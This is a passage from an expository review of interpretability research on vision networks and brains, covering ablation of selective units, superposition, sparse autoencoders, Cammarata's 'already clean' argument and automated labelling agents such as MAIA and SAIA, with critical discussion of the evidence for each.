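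A negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, an $\alpha$ of −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was the same as in the ordinary network. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at an $\alpha$ of 5 the ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

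Selectivity might have shifted from single units to combinations of units, which the index doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they changed little. They conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

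This is strong evidence about what networks can do without, but it doesn't contradict the results for beds and ski resorts. An ordinary network can depend on its bed unit even if a different training method would have produced a network without one. The experiment also concerns only selectivity for classes. A curve detector responds to curves in many kinds of object, so its class selectivity may be low even though it detects a clear feature. Morcos and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that they had not measured selectivity for features.

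### Removing whole groups of selective units

More recent studies remove all the units that a localiser finds for one category, much as a brain injury can destroy a whole patch of cortex. Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs one ability and spares another, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. This rules out the possibility that one task is simply easier to disrupt. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) removed units selective for different categories from a self-supervised network and found separate deficits of this kind.

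*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on a much larger model, which processes images, sound and text. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, gave its units positions on a flat sheet, and trained it further so that neighbouring units responded alike. Units that preferred faces then formed clusters, as they do in the brain. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the part that processes images reduced face identification to almost zero but largely preserved accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units selective for bodies, scenes or objects left face identification almost intact. When the researchers instead raised the activity of 15% of the face-selective units, the model reported a face in nearly every image, whatever the image showed.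 Raising the activity of the body, scene and object units had similar but much weaker effects.

The face units in this model were not especially selective, responding to faces on average only 0.36 standard deviations more strongly than to other categories. They would not qualify as face detectors by the standards of Gale and colleagues, but the model could hardly identify a face without the strongest of them. A network can evidently depend on many units that each have only a weak preference. The extra training may have helped by grouping face-selective units together, although AlKhamissi and colleagues note that similar ablations are possible in models without a spatial layout.

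Dipani and Ratan Murty also removed selective units, but from a model that uses a network's responses to predict brain activity. Without the face, body and scene units, the model predicted activity in the FFA, EBA and PPA about as well as before, and it did much worse with only those units. The remaining units must therefore carry much of the same information. A network can need its face units to identify faces even though a researcher can predict FFA activity without them, so units are "necessary" only for a particular task.

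*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) extends the evidence on redundancy to transformers. The researchers kept between 1 and 50 of the most influential neurons in each layer and set a random share of the others to zero, from 10% to all of them. They found that most neurons were redundant and that a small subset accounted for most of the effect on accuracy. They chose the neurons by their influence on the output, not with a localiser, so we can't tell from this result whether the important neurons are also the selective ones.

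## Single units or directions across many units

The methods described so far examine one unit at a time, on the assumption that a unit responds to one feature. Many units do not fit this assumption. The best-known exception is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* treats such polysemantic units as a major obstacle to explaining a network. If a later unit receives input from 4e:55, a researcher cannot tell from the weight alone whether the connection carries information about cats, cars or both.

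Neuroscientists ran into the same problem earlier and began to study many cells together. Many interpretability researchers have made a similar change and now study directions, which are weighted combinations of many units, instead of single units. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had described the cat and car unit argued that this change was based on a misreading.

### From single cells to populations

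*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) traces the interest in single cells to the neuron doctrine, the hypothesis that each sensory neuron encodes one meaningful feature. Hubel and Wiesel's cells, which responded most strongly to lines of one orientation, fit this hypothesis well. Taken to its extreme, the doctrine implies a "grandmother cell" that responds only to one's grandmother. Recording equipment probably encouraged this view, since an electrode that records one cell at a time can only show what that cell does.

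Later recordings turned up many cells with mixed selectivity, which respond to several features that seem unrelated. Such cells are hard to name, but they can be useful. Imagine one cell that responds to faces ($F$) and another that responds to anything on the left ($L$), with each response either 0 or 1. A later cell that only adds up weighted inputs cannot single out two cases, faces on the left and other things on the right. It can if a third cell, $M$, responds only to faces on the left, because

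$$1-F-L+2M$$

equals 1 in those two cases and 0 in the other two.

Neuroscientists therefore increasingly analyse the whole population. They treat the activity of $N$ neurons as a point in a space with $N$ axes, one per neuron, and look for directions that correspond to features of the stimulus. *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin et al., 2024) describes a similar shift in research on artificial networks. An early sign was Morcos and colleagues' finding that removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. DeepMind (2018) compared this with evidence from neuroscience that "confusing" neurons can be quite informative.

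### When features do not line up with units

A unit can be polysemantic even though the layer as a whole is orderly. Take a layer with two units, and photographs that contain a cat feature of strength $a$ and a car feature of strength $b$. The units compute

$$r_1=a+b,\qquad r_2=a-b$$

where both values are the totals before the network replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Photograph | $a$ | $b$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | $r_1+r_2$ | $r_1-r_2$ |
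|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Clear car | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 10 |
| Faint cat | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Cat beside a car | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Unit 1's top images are a mixture of cats and cars. Unit 2's top images show only cats, which is also misleading because cars drive the unit as far below zero as cats drive it above. Adding the two units' activations, which reads the layer along the direction (1, 1), gives $2a$, which ranks the photographs by the cat feature alone. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, along (1, −1), gives $2b$, which ranks them by the car feature alone.

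As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a layer like this is not in superposition. Its two features have perpendicular directions across its two units, so they don't interfere with each other. Superposition is the stronger hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so the features interfere.

With three features in two units, for example, the best arrangement spaces the directions 120° apart. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. The next layer can set the negative values to zero, so they cause no error. If two features are present at once, the reading for each falls to 0.5. How well this works therefore depends on how rare the features are. When each one independently appears at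 10% of image positions, roughly the rate at which curve detectors fire according to *Curve Detectors*, a feature that is present coincides with at least one of the other two 19% of the time. At 1% of positions, the figure is 2%. The overlap is also smaller in larger layers. Two random directions in a layer of 480 units typically overlap by only about 0.05, instead of 0.5.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

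A layer has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a method for choosing among them. The most common one is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the layer's activity $r$ as a sum of a few directions:

$$f_i=\max(0,\;e_i^\top r+c_i),\qquad \hat r=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $d_i$ is its direction, and $e_i$, $c_i$ and $b$ are further numbers that the autoencoder learns. Training minimises

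$$\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

with every $d_i$ held to a length of 1. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder does best when it can describe each image with few features.

In the example with two units, a clear cat produces the activity (5, 5). If the dictionary contains only the units' axes, the autoencoder needs two features with activities of 5 each, a total of 10. A single feature along the diagonal reconstructs the same point with an activity of 7.07, so the penalty is lower. If clear cats instead produced (5, 0), one feature along the axis of unit 1 would need an activity of 5, while two diagonal features would need a total of 7.07. The method can therefore return the units themselves when the features line up with them.

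In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as its layer had units. Gorton recorded activity at ten positions in each ImageNet training photograph and trained on 5 billion examples. Most positions show background and produce little activity, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to their activity. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied a variant to the later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, that keeps the $k$ most active features and sets the rest to zero.

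### Running the earlier experiments on a direction

Once a researcher has a direction $u$, it can take the place of a unit in every experiment described so far. Its response to an image $x$ is

$$f_u(x)=\sum_k u_k\,r_k(x)$$

The top natural images are the photographs with the highest $f_u$. Stimulus optimisation works unchanged, because the gradient of $f_u$ is the same weighted sum of the units' gradients. Shinkle and Lescroart did much the same when they optimised images for voxels through regression weights. The researcher plots $f_u$ against orientation to get a tuning curve, and compares the average $f_u$ between categories to run a localiser. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) shows the most exciting and most inhibiting photographs for both units and directions in InceptionV1.

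Ablating a direction removes only the part of the activity along it, so with $u$ of length 1, $r$ becomes $r-(u^\top r)\,u$. In the example, removing the direction (1, 1) changes the cat's activity from (5, 5) to (0, 0) and leaves the car's at (5, −5). Removing unit 1 instead changes the cat's activity to (0, 5), so the next layer would receive half the cat's original activity plus a negative amount of the car's.

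Because researchers can choose any direction, they can also easily find one that separates two sets of images by chance. In a layer with 256 units, they can find a direction that gives any responses they choose to up to 256 images, as long as the images' activity patterns are linearly independent. A direction that separates 100 photographs of wheels from 100 other photographs is therefore not evidence that the network represents wheels unless it also separates new photographs. Single units are less prone to this problem because researchers have only 256 to choose from.

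### Testing whether directions are easier to interpret

Klindt and colleagues wanted to compare units and directions without asking people about each one. Their interpretability index takes the five photographs that excite a direction most and averages the similarity over the pairs:

$$II(u)=\operatorname{mean}_{j,k}\;\mathrm{sim}(x_j,x_k)$$

They mostly measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activity that two images cause inside a trained network. To check it against human judgement, they used data from Zimmermann and colleagues, whose participants chose which of two new images would also excite a unit. The automated version chooses the image with the closest match among the unit's nine top images. In the early layers of a ResNet50, its agreement with people reached 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was poorer in later layers, so they did most of their analysis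 on one early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10.

Klindt and colleagues found directions with K-means, which sorts images into groups that produce similar activity and uses the centre of each group as a direction. The 256 directions scored higher on the interpretability index than the 256 units. They also scored higher than directions from a sparse autoencoder, with an average of −0.0159 compared with −0.0188 (the scale is arbitrary, and higher is better). The advantage held for colour, LPIPS and category labels, and was largest for colour and smallest for labels. The researchers also added pairs of units. Most pairs were less interpretable than the better of the two units alone, but many were more interpretable.

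The same analysis gave similar results for the brain. One dataset contained the responses of 449 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex to 1,379 images, and its directions corresponded to faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters. Directions again did better than single neurons in a face area with 159 recorded neurons, and better than single voxels in brain scans of people. Klindt and colleagues suggest that the brain may use superposition too.

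These results support studying directions, but they are weaker evidence for superposition. The example with $a+b$ and $a-b$ also produces as many clean directions as units, without any superposition. K-means also has a built-in advantage, because images that produce similar activity in an early layer tend to look alike. When Klindt and colleagues repeated the test on untrained networks, the directions were already more interpretable than the units. A gap in interpretability therefore does not prove that training has spread features across units.

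Colin and colleagues tested people directly, starting from 80 units in 43 layers of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which expresses the layer's activity for each photograph as a sum of a few patterns in non-negative amounts. They used the pattern that was most often the strongest as the direction to compare with the unit.

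Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on units or all on directions. Each trial showed nine photographs that excited the unit or direction strongly and nine that excited it least. The participant then decided which of two further photographs belonged with the first nine. The researchers recruited 560 people and analysed the 15,720 responses of the 393 who passed the practice trials and attention checks.

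| Experiment | Participants analysed | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| I | 138 | The basic task |
| II | 133 | Weak and strong photographs came from similar categories where possible |
| III | 122 | Synthetic images accompanied the photographs |

Participants did significantly better with directions in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. Participants can solve some trials by noticing, for example, that the photographs that strongly excite a unit all show monkeys, without knowing what about monkeys excites it. Experiment II made this shortcut harder, and performance on units in the last block of layers dropped sharply, although the overall difference between Experiments I and II was not significant. Colin and colleagues say they only partly removed the shortcut.

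This is the strongest human evidence in favour of directions, but the selection method favours them. If 160 of a unit's top 300 photographs show cats and 140 show cars, participants shown the unit's images see a mixture, while those shown the direction's images see only cats. The second group's task is easier because the cars are missing, and explaining the whole unit would require a second direction. Colin and colleagues call what they measured visual coherence, a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group images correctly without being able to explain what the images have in common.

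They also compared how much the network relies on single units and on directions. Removing a direction lowered the score for the image's category more than removing a unit did, especially in deep layers. Some of this difference is expected, since a direction usually involves many units and removing it can take away more activity. The comparison would be more informative if both ablations removed the same amount of activity.

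### New curve detectors in an old network

Gorton chose InceptionV1 because researchers already knew its curve detectors so well that anything new sparse autoencoders found there would be easy to recognise. The autoencoders recovered directions that closely match the ten known units in mixed3b, and others that respond to curves at orientations where no unit does. Gorton measured these directions with the same drawn curves and tuning curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used for the units.

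Mixed3b unit 359 is one of the units that respond to curves in two orientations. Gorton's autoencoder also split this unit mainly into three features, with one detector for each curve and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties on activity. As the penalty rose, the detector for both curves weakened and the two single-curve detectors grew stronger.

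Other units split in a similar way. Unit 376 in the same layer responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the autoencoder separated a general boundary detector from one specific to fur. Unit 44 in conv2d1, which earlier researchers could not categorise, split into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrast and more complex patterns of stripes. Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of activity for each feature, which guards against names that fit only the strongest responses. But Gorton presents these as examples and does not claim to have tested the trend systematically.

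It is less clear what the new curve detectors reveal about the network. Orientation is continuous, so two units that prefer curves at 0° and 30° may both respond at 15°, and their sum can peak there. An autoencoder with eight times as many features as the layer has units can easily add a feature at 15° even if the network already handles that orientation through the two units. A higher penalty also favors splitting the double detector, whether or not the next layer treats the two curves separately. Following the weights forward from each new direction would test whether the next layer treats it separately.

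To save computing power, Gorton first trained the autoencoder for mixed3b on only one of the layer's parallel branches. Gorton later trained another autoencoder on all of mixed3b and found that many features spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with 5×5 filters. The features from the first analysis remain valid, but that analysis must have missed others.

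### The case that the units were never tangled

Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, helped write both *Zoom In* and *Curve Detectors*. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers should go back to studying units. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, challenges both of the classic examples.

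One is the cat and car unit, 4e:55. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report for the technology outlet Leiphone, describes how the team re-examined it. They adjusted stimulus optimisation so that the image had to excite the network along the same route as real photographs, and they studied what suppresses the unit as well as what excites it. They concluded that it detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the spray from fireboats excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

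The other example is a circuit in which a car detector feeds a group of units that seemed to detect dogs. *Zoom In* described this as the network storing a car feature among unrelated dog units, from which later units could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. After tracing gradients and removing connections, the team concluded that the supposed dog units detect symmetrical things facing the camera. Stimulus optimisation tended to produce dogs because ImageNet contains so many of them.

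| Observation in InceptionV1 | Explanation by superposition | Cammarata's explanation | An experiment that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4e:55 responds to cat faces and car fronts | Two unrelated features share a unit | The unit detects V shapes | Plain drawings of V shapes, and cats and cars without a V |
| A car detector feeds dog units | The network stores cars among dog units | The units detect things facing the camera | Cars from the side, and frontal objects that are neither dogs nor cars |
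| Late layers look incoherent | The network has more features than units | The architecture made late layers overflow, and weak tools exaggerated it | Blind ratings of units and directions in both the old and the new network |

Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. He reports that 99–100% of the units in the last layer were then easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable units in that layer of the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had, for example, a single unit for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate units for specific cars. This fits poorly with superposition, which predicts that a small network will combine unrelated features instead of merging similar ones.

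In a harsher version of the test, the team cut layer 3b from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten units stayed interpretable but became broader, with one unit for curves and rings replacing ten separate curve detectors. Features from a sparse autoencoder responded several times more broadly than the original units, which would be odd if the autoencoder were separating mixtures. The compression result is less decisive than it looks, because superposition works best for rare features and curves appear almost everywhere in photographs. Comparing versions of the whole network at different sizes tests the superposition hypothesis better, because they include late layers that respond to rarer things.

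Cammarata accepts that some units still respond to several things. He explains most of these cases by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit acquires new responses during training in small steps, each related to an earlier one. In one example, a unit for yellow rapeseed flowers starts responding to other yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to green broccoli. The flowers and the broccoli seem unrelated without the steps between them. Cammarata says the units that were hardest to interpret in the original architecture developed this way when he retrained it. But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two images, so the explanation needs evidence from training that the unit went through the steps in that order.

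### Replies, and what an independent check would need

Reactions ranged from enthusiasm to dismissal. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay is little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

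Later work has concentrated on language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's companion paper, report that single neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. inneratom-ai (2026) argues the other side in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measures how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, down from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. None of these measurements can show whether 4e:55 detects V shapes.

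The figure of 99–100% for the retrained vision network is a judgement by the team that proposed the hypothesis, based on its own optimised images and readings. Cammarata warns that the exact share in language models depends on how weak a response counts and on what counts as "one thing". The same choices affect the figure for vision units. The comparison with the original network also mixes a change of architecture with a change of tools, because the early verdict on InceptionV1 came from older tools. Separating the two effects would require applying the new tools to both networks and having people rate the units without knowing which network they came from. Adding directions from a sparse autoencoder to the same test would show whether the units are the better choice.

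The raters should also have to make predictions, as in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), where participants study a feature and then click where they expect to find it in a new image. For Cammarata's units, the team would need to finalize its descriptions before the test, and the new photographs should include some that fit a description but do not excite the unit. Otherwise, a vague description would score too well. For example, suppose 20% of photographs contain a V shape and 4e:55 responds strongly to 1%. Even if every photograph that excites the unit contains a V, the description "V shape" would be wrong about 95% of the photographs it fits.

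## Software agents that run the experiments

Cammarata and colleagues spent months studying ten curve detectors, and a single layer of a convolutional network can have hundreds of units, so since 2024 researchers have been giving this work to AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through other software and uses the result to choose the next one. The agents follow the same steps as a neuroscientist recording from a cell, who guesses what the cell responds to, designs a stimulus to test the guess, records the response and revises the guess.

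### How MAIA works

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first agent to run such experiments with images. MAIA uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts text and images. GPT-4V receives a task, such as describing one unit, and a list of tools. It writes a short Python program that calls the tools, and MAIA runs the program and returns the results to GPT-4V.

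| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Unit query | The unit's highest activation for each image, and a copy of the image with the most exciting region highlighted |
| Top natural images | The 15 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that excite the unit most |
| Image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | A new image for each written prompt |
| Image editor (InstructPix2Pix) | A generated image and a copy altered by a written instruction |
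| Describer | A description of the highlighted regions by a second copy of GPT-4V that does not know the earlier results |
| Log | A record of the images and activations for later steps |

GPT-4V usually starts with the natural images that activate the unit most. It then lists several hypotheses, both general and very specific, and writes programs to test them. It has instructions to stop only when it is confident. It then outputs a description and a short label, such as "wheels on cars". If the unit responds to several concepts, MAIA should list them all.

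### From "dogs" to "grass around a dog"

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons to test MAIA on units whose behavior they already knew. Each one contains a program that searches an image for the object named in a text prompt, and the neuron's activation is the program's confidence that the object is there. Some synthetic neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two, such as a dog or a horse. Conditional neurons respond to one concept only when another is also present, such as grass only in images that contain a dog.

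In a hypothetical session with this neuron, the top photographs all show dogs on lawns, so the first hypothesis is "dogs". The agent generates an image of "a dog standing on the grass" and makes three edited copies, replacing the grass with sand, the dog with a lion, or both. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts. The activations are invented, but the edits resemble the examples in MAIA's instructions.

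| Image | "Dogs" | "Grass" | "Dogs or grass" | "Grass, if there is a dog" | Measured activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | High | High | High | High | 0.6 |
| Dog on sand | High | None | High | None | 0 |
| Lion on grass | None | High | High | None | 0 |
| Lion on sand | None | None | None | None | 0 |

Only the last hypothesis fits. A neuron that responded to dogs only when there was grass would give the same four numbers, but the highlighted region would be the dog, and here it is the lawn. The lion also rules out the broader label "grass surrounding animals". If the activation stays near 0.6 when further edits make the dog sit or run, the dog's posture does not matter, and the agent can report "grass around a dog".

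The top 15 photographs alone could not have settled this, because they could be the same for all four kinds of unit. MILAN, the main method that Rott Shaham and colleagues compared with MAIA, is a captioning network trained on people's descriptions of units. It describes a unit using only that unit's top photographs.

### What the 2024 scores show

For the synthetic neurons, Rott Shaham and colleagues showed people the built-in concept and two labels and asked which label matched it better. People preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons. Eight interpretability researchers had also labelled a quarter of the neurons using MAIA's tools, and people preferred MAIA's labels to theirs in 53% of comparisons. That second result is effectively a tie, because it rests on only about 210 judgements (a quarter of 85 neurons, with ten judges each) and has a margin of error of around seven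 points. The test is also biased towards units that are easy to describe, because the object-finding program cannot imitate an edge detector or a unit that responds to the radial pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels.

Real units have no known correct label, so Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether the labels predicted activations. They sampled 100 units from each of three networks: ResNet-152, the image network of CLIP (a model trained on images and captions), and a vision transformer called DINO. A language model wrote prompts for images that should excite the unit if a label was right, and for unrelated images, such as a red bus. For each label, another copy of the language model chose the seven best-matching and seven least-matching of all the prompts, and an image generator drew them. In a separate test, people read a description and chose which of four sets of photographs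 excited the unit, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Test | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra activation from matching images, ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| Extra activation from matching images, CLIP | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.40 |
| Correct choices by people, ResNet-152 | 66% | Not tested | 79% | 85% |
| Correct choices by people, CLIP | 57% | Not tested | 65% | 70% |
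| Correct choices by people, DINO | 48% | Not tested | 67% | 81% |

MAIA beat MILAN throughout. CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, did slightly better than MAIA on the two convolutional networks but much worse on DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe MAIA's labels as often on par with the experts'. That is fair for the activation test on CLIP but too generous for the test with people, where the experts' descriptions were more useful for all three networks.

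The best evidence that running experiments helps comes from a task designed to make the top images misleading. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on generated pictures of four dog breeds, with each breed tied to a particular kind of background. On test pictures with different pairings, the network's accuracy was 73.1%. MAIA tested 50 units from the final layer with different breeds and backgrounds, and kept the 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed regardless of background. A simple classifier using only those units reached 83.7%. When the researchers instead chose units from descriptions of the top images by GPT-4V, the same language model that MAIA uses, the classifier reached only 69.0%. The gain might be smaller for photographs, because the dog pictures came from an earlier version of MAIA's own image generator.

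### How a session goes wrong

MAIA sometimes shows confirmation bias. In one session it generated an underwater image that excited the unit more than any of the top photographs did. It then stopped and gave a label that fitted that one image, without testing anything more general. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they tell GPT-4V to update its hypotheses only when activations are higher than in previous experiments, even though the informative results in the session with the grass neuron were activations of zero.

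The image tools cause other errors. InstructPix2Pix may leave an object in place, replace the wrong one, or change far more of the picture than instructed. If replacing the grass with sand also shrinks the dog, a drop in activation no longer shows that the grass mattered. Stable Diffusion has trouble leaving out expected objects, such as the flag on a flagpole, so MAIA is instructed to request replacements instead of removals. Using DALL-E 3, a better generator, raised the scores for ResNet-152 and CLIP. However, DALL-E 3 also generated the test images, so part of the gain may come from using the same generator for the experiments and the test.

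A label can also read well but be too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that most human studies test only whether a label fits the images that excite a unit most. This measures recall, the share of exciting images that the label covers. "Dogs" would have perfect recall for the grass neuron, even if three quarters of the dogs in the dataset were indoors and did not activate it. MAIA's tests have a similar weakness, because a label as broad as "dogs" is enough to tell a dog on a lawn from a red bus.

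Oikarinen and colleagues instead measured how well a unit's activation correlates with whether the label fits each image, across the whole dataset. Asking three people about every image would cost about $600 per label, so they showed people mainly the most informative images and corrected for this selection, which made the study about 30 times cheaper. A statistical method for combining several people's error-prone answers cut the cost roughly fivefold again, bringing the total from an estimated $108,000 down to $720. Linear Explanations, which describe a unit as a weighted sum such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, did best overall in two vision models, ahead of MAIA and another method based on language models. Two of the researchers had developed Linear Explanations, and its graded descriptions suit a test based on correlation. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that an agent gives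 the best label.

### Agents that check their own conclusions

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) added a test that the agent has to pass before it stops. The agent, SAIA, looks for the properties that a whole model relies on to recognise an object. It begins with a session like MAIA's, after which it might conclude that a model responds to teddy bears in educational settings. A separate copy of the language model then writes prompts for images of teddy bears in such settings and elsewhere. If the scores for the two sets of generated images do not clearly differ, SAIA receives the results and starts another round. In this example, it found that pictures of children playing with the bear scored highest. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

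Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with built-in dependencies, such as a bird detector whose score drops unless the bird is on a beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. They also beat the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so the improvement does not come only from more attempts. The improvement is modest, though, because when GPT-4 compared descriptions with the built-in dependency, it chose SAIA's over other methods' only about 60% of the time, even for strong dependencies.

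The difference was larger for models with two dependencies. Among five models that required both properties, such as a detector for wooden benches on beaches, SAIA found both properties in four and the MAIA-style agent found both in none. But when either property was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five models. The self-check helps explain this. If the model requires wood and a beach, the incomplete answer "wooden benches" fails the check because most generated wooden benches are not on beaches and score low. If either is enough, the same answer passes because all wooden benches score high and most other benches score low.

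SAIA also did worse on dependencies that contradict common associations, as with an apron detector that responds only to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the language model's learned associations limit which hypotheses it generates.

Simpler loops can also produce good labels by some measures. LINE, a loop by Zaigrajew and colleagues that proposes concepts and generates pictures of them, needs only an 8-billion-parameter language model and ten proposals per unit. For one unit, the proposals moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and a final step that generalises from the best concepts produced "physical exercise". In a ResNet-50, pictures of LINE's chosen concept excited the unit more than control images an average of 97% of the time, compared with 85–88% for three earlier methods. But the correlation between the unit's activity and how well images matched the label was only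 0.08, and the earlier methods had even lower correlations. An image-text model scored the matches, and its errors may have lowered the correlations. Still, a label can name something that strongly excites a unit and explain very little of its activity on ordinary images.

Agents no longer need the largest commercial models. In 2024, the freely available alternatives to GPT-4V often copied the example experiments from MAIA's instructions, and one reported an activation for an image it had never generated. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs MAIA on local models to label features, and tells the agent to conclude after 25 rounds.

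Giving an agent more freedom does not always help. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain components of language models and compared its answers with six published analyses. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component but did no better than its underlying language model did when answering in one pass from a fixed set of results. That model also appeared to have memorized at least one of the published analyses. The same could easily happen with InceptionV1, where an agent could call 3b:379 a curve detector from memory, without running any experiments.

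### Describing monkey neurons in words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied automated description to 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4 of macaques. They worked on digital twins of the neurons, in four steps:

1. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, writes captions detailed enough for someone to redraw the images.
2. The twin predicts each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the researchers keep the 15 that excite it most. For neurons with graded responses to most images, they also keep the 15 that suppress it most.
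3. Gemini compares the captions in each set and describes what excites or suppresses the neuron.
4. An image generator draws new pictures from the description. A program shifts, rotates and rescales them to get the strongest or weakest predicted response.

Unlike MAIA, this method does not revise the description after the test. Gemini compares captions instead of images because current models are better at finding what many texts have in common than what many images do. The V1 descriptions mention edges, orientation and fine or coarse detail, while those for V4 combine shape, colour and texture. For example, one V4 neuron responds most strongly to glossy, eye-like spots.

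| Neurons and target response | Reached with pictures from the description | Reached with random images |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above 95% of photographs | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above 99% of photographs | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, below 95% of photographs | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above 95% of photographs | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, below 95% of photographs | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, but the test is easier than it looks. A generated picture counts as in the top 5% if it ranks among the top 60,000 of 1.2 million photographs, while each description came from the top 15. The percentages also count only the best generated picture for each neuron. The best of ten random images would land in the top 5% for about 40% of neurons, so the 8.8% in the table suggests that the random baseline did not use the best of ten. Even the best of ten random images would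 reach the top 1% for only about 10% of neurons, far below the 84.4% for the descriptions.

Lad and colleagues regard the V1 results as a check on their method, because the method rediscovered orientation tuning without being given any neuroscience. But they instructed Gemini to report orientation, which makes the rediscovery less impressive. Verbal descriptions also specified a feature's position and angle poorly, so the method needs the final search over positions and rotations. This imprecision may also be why the method often failed to describe what suppresses V1 neurons.

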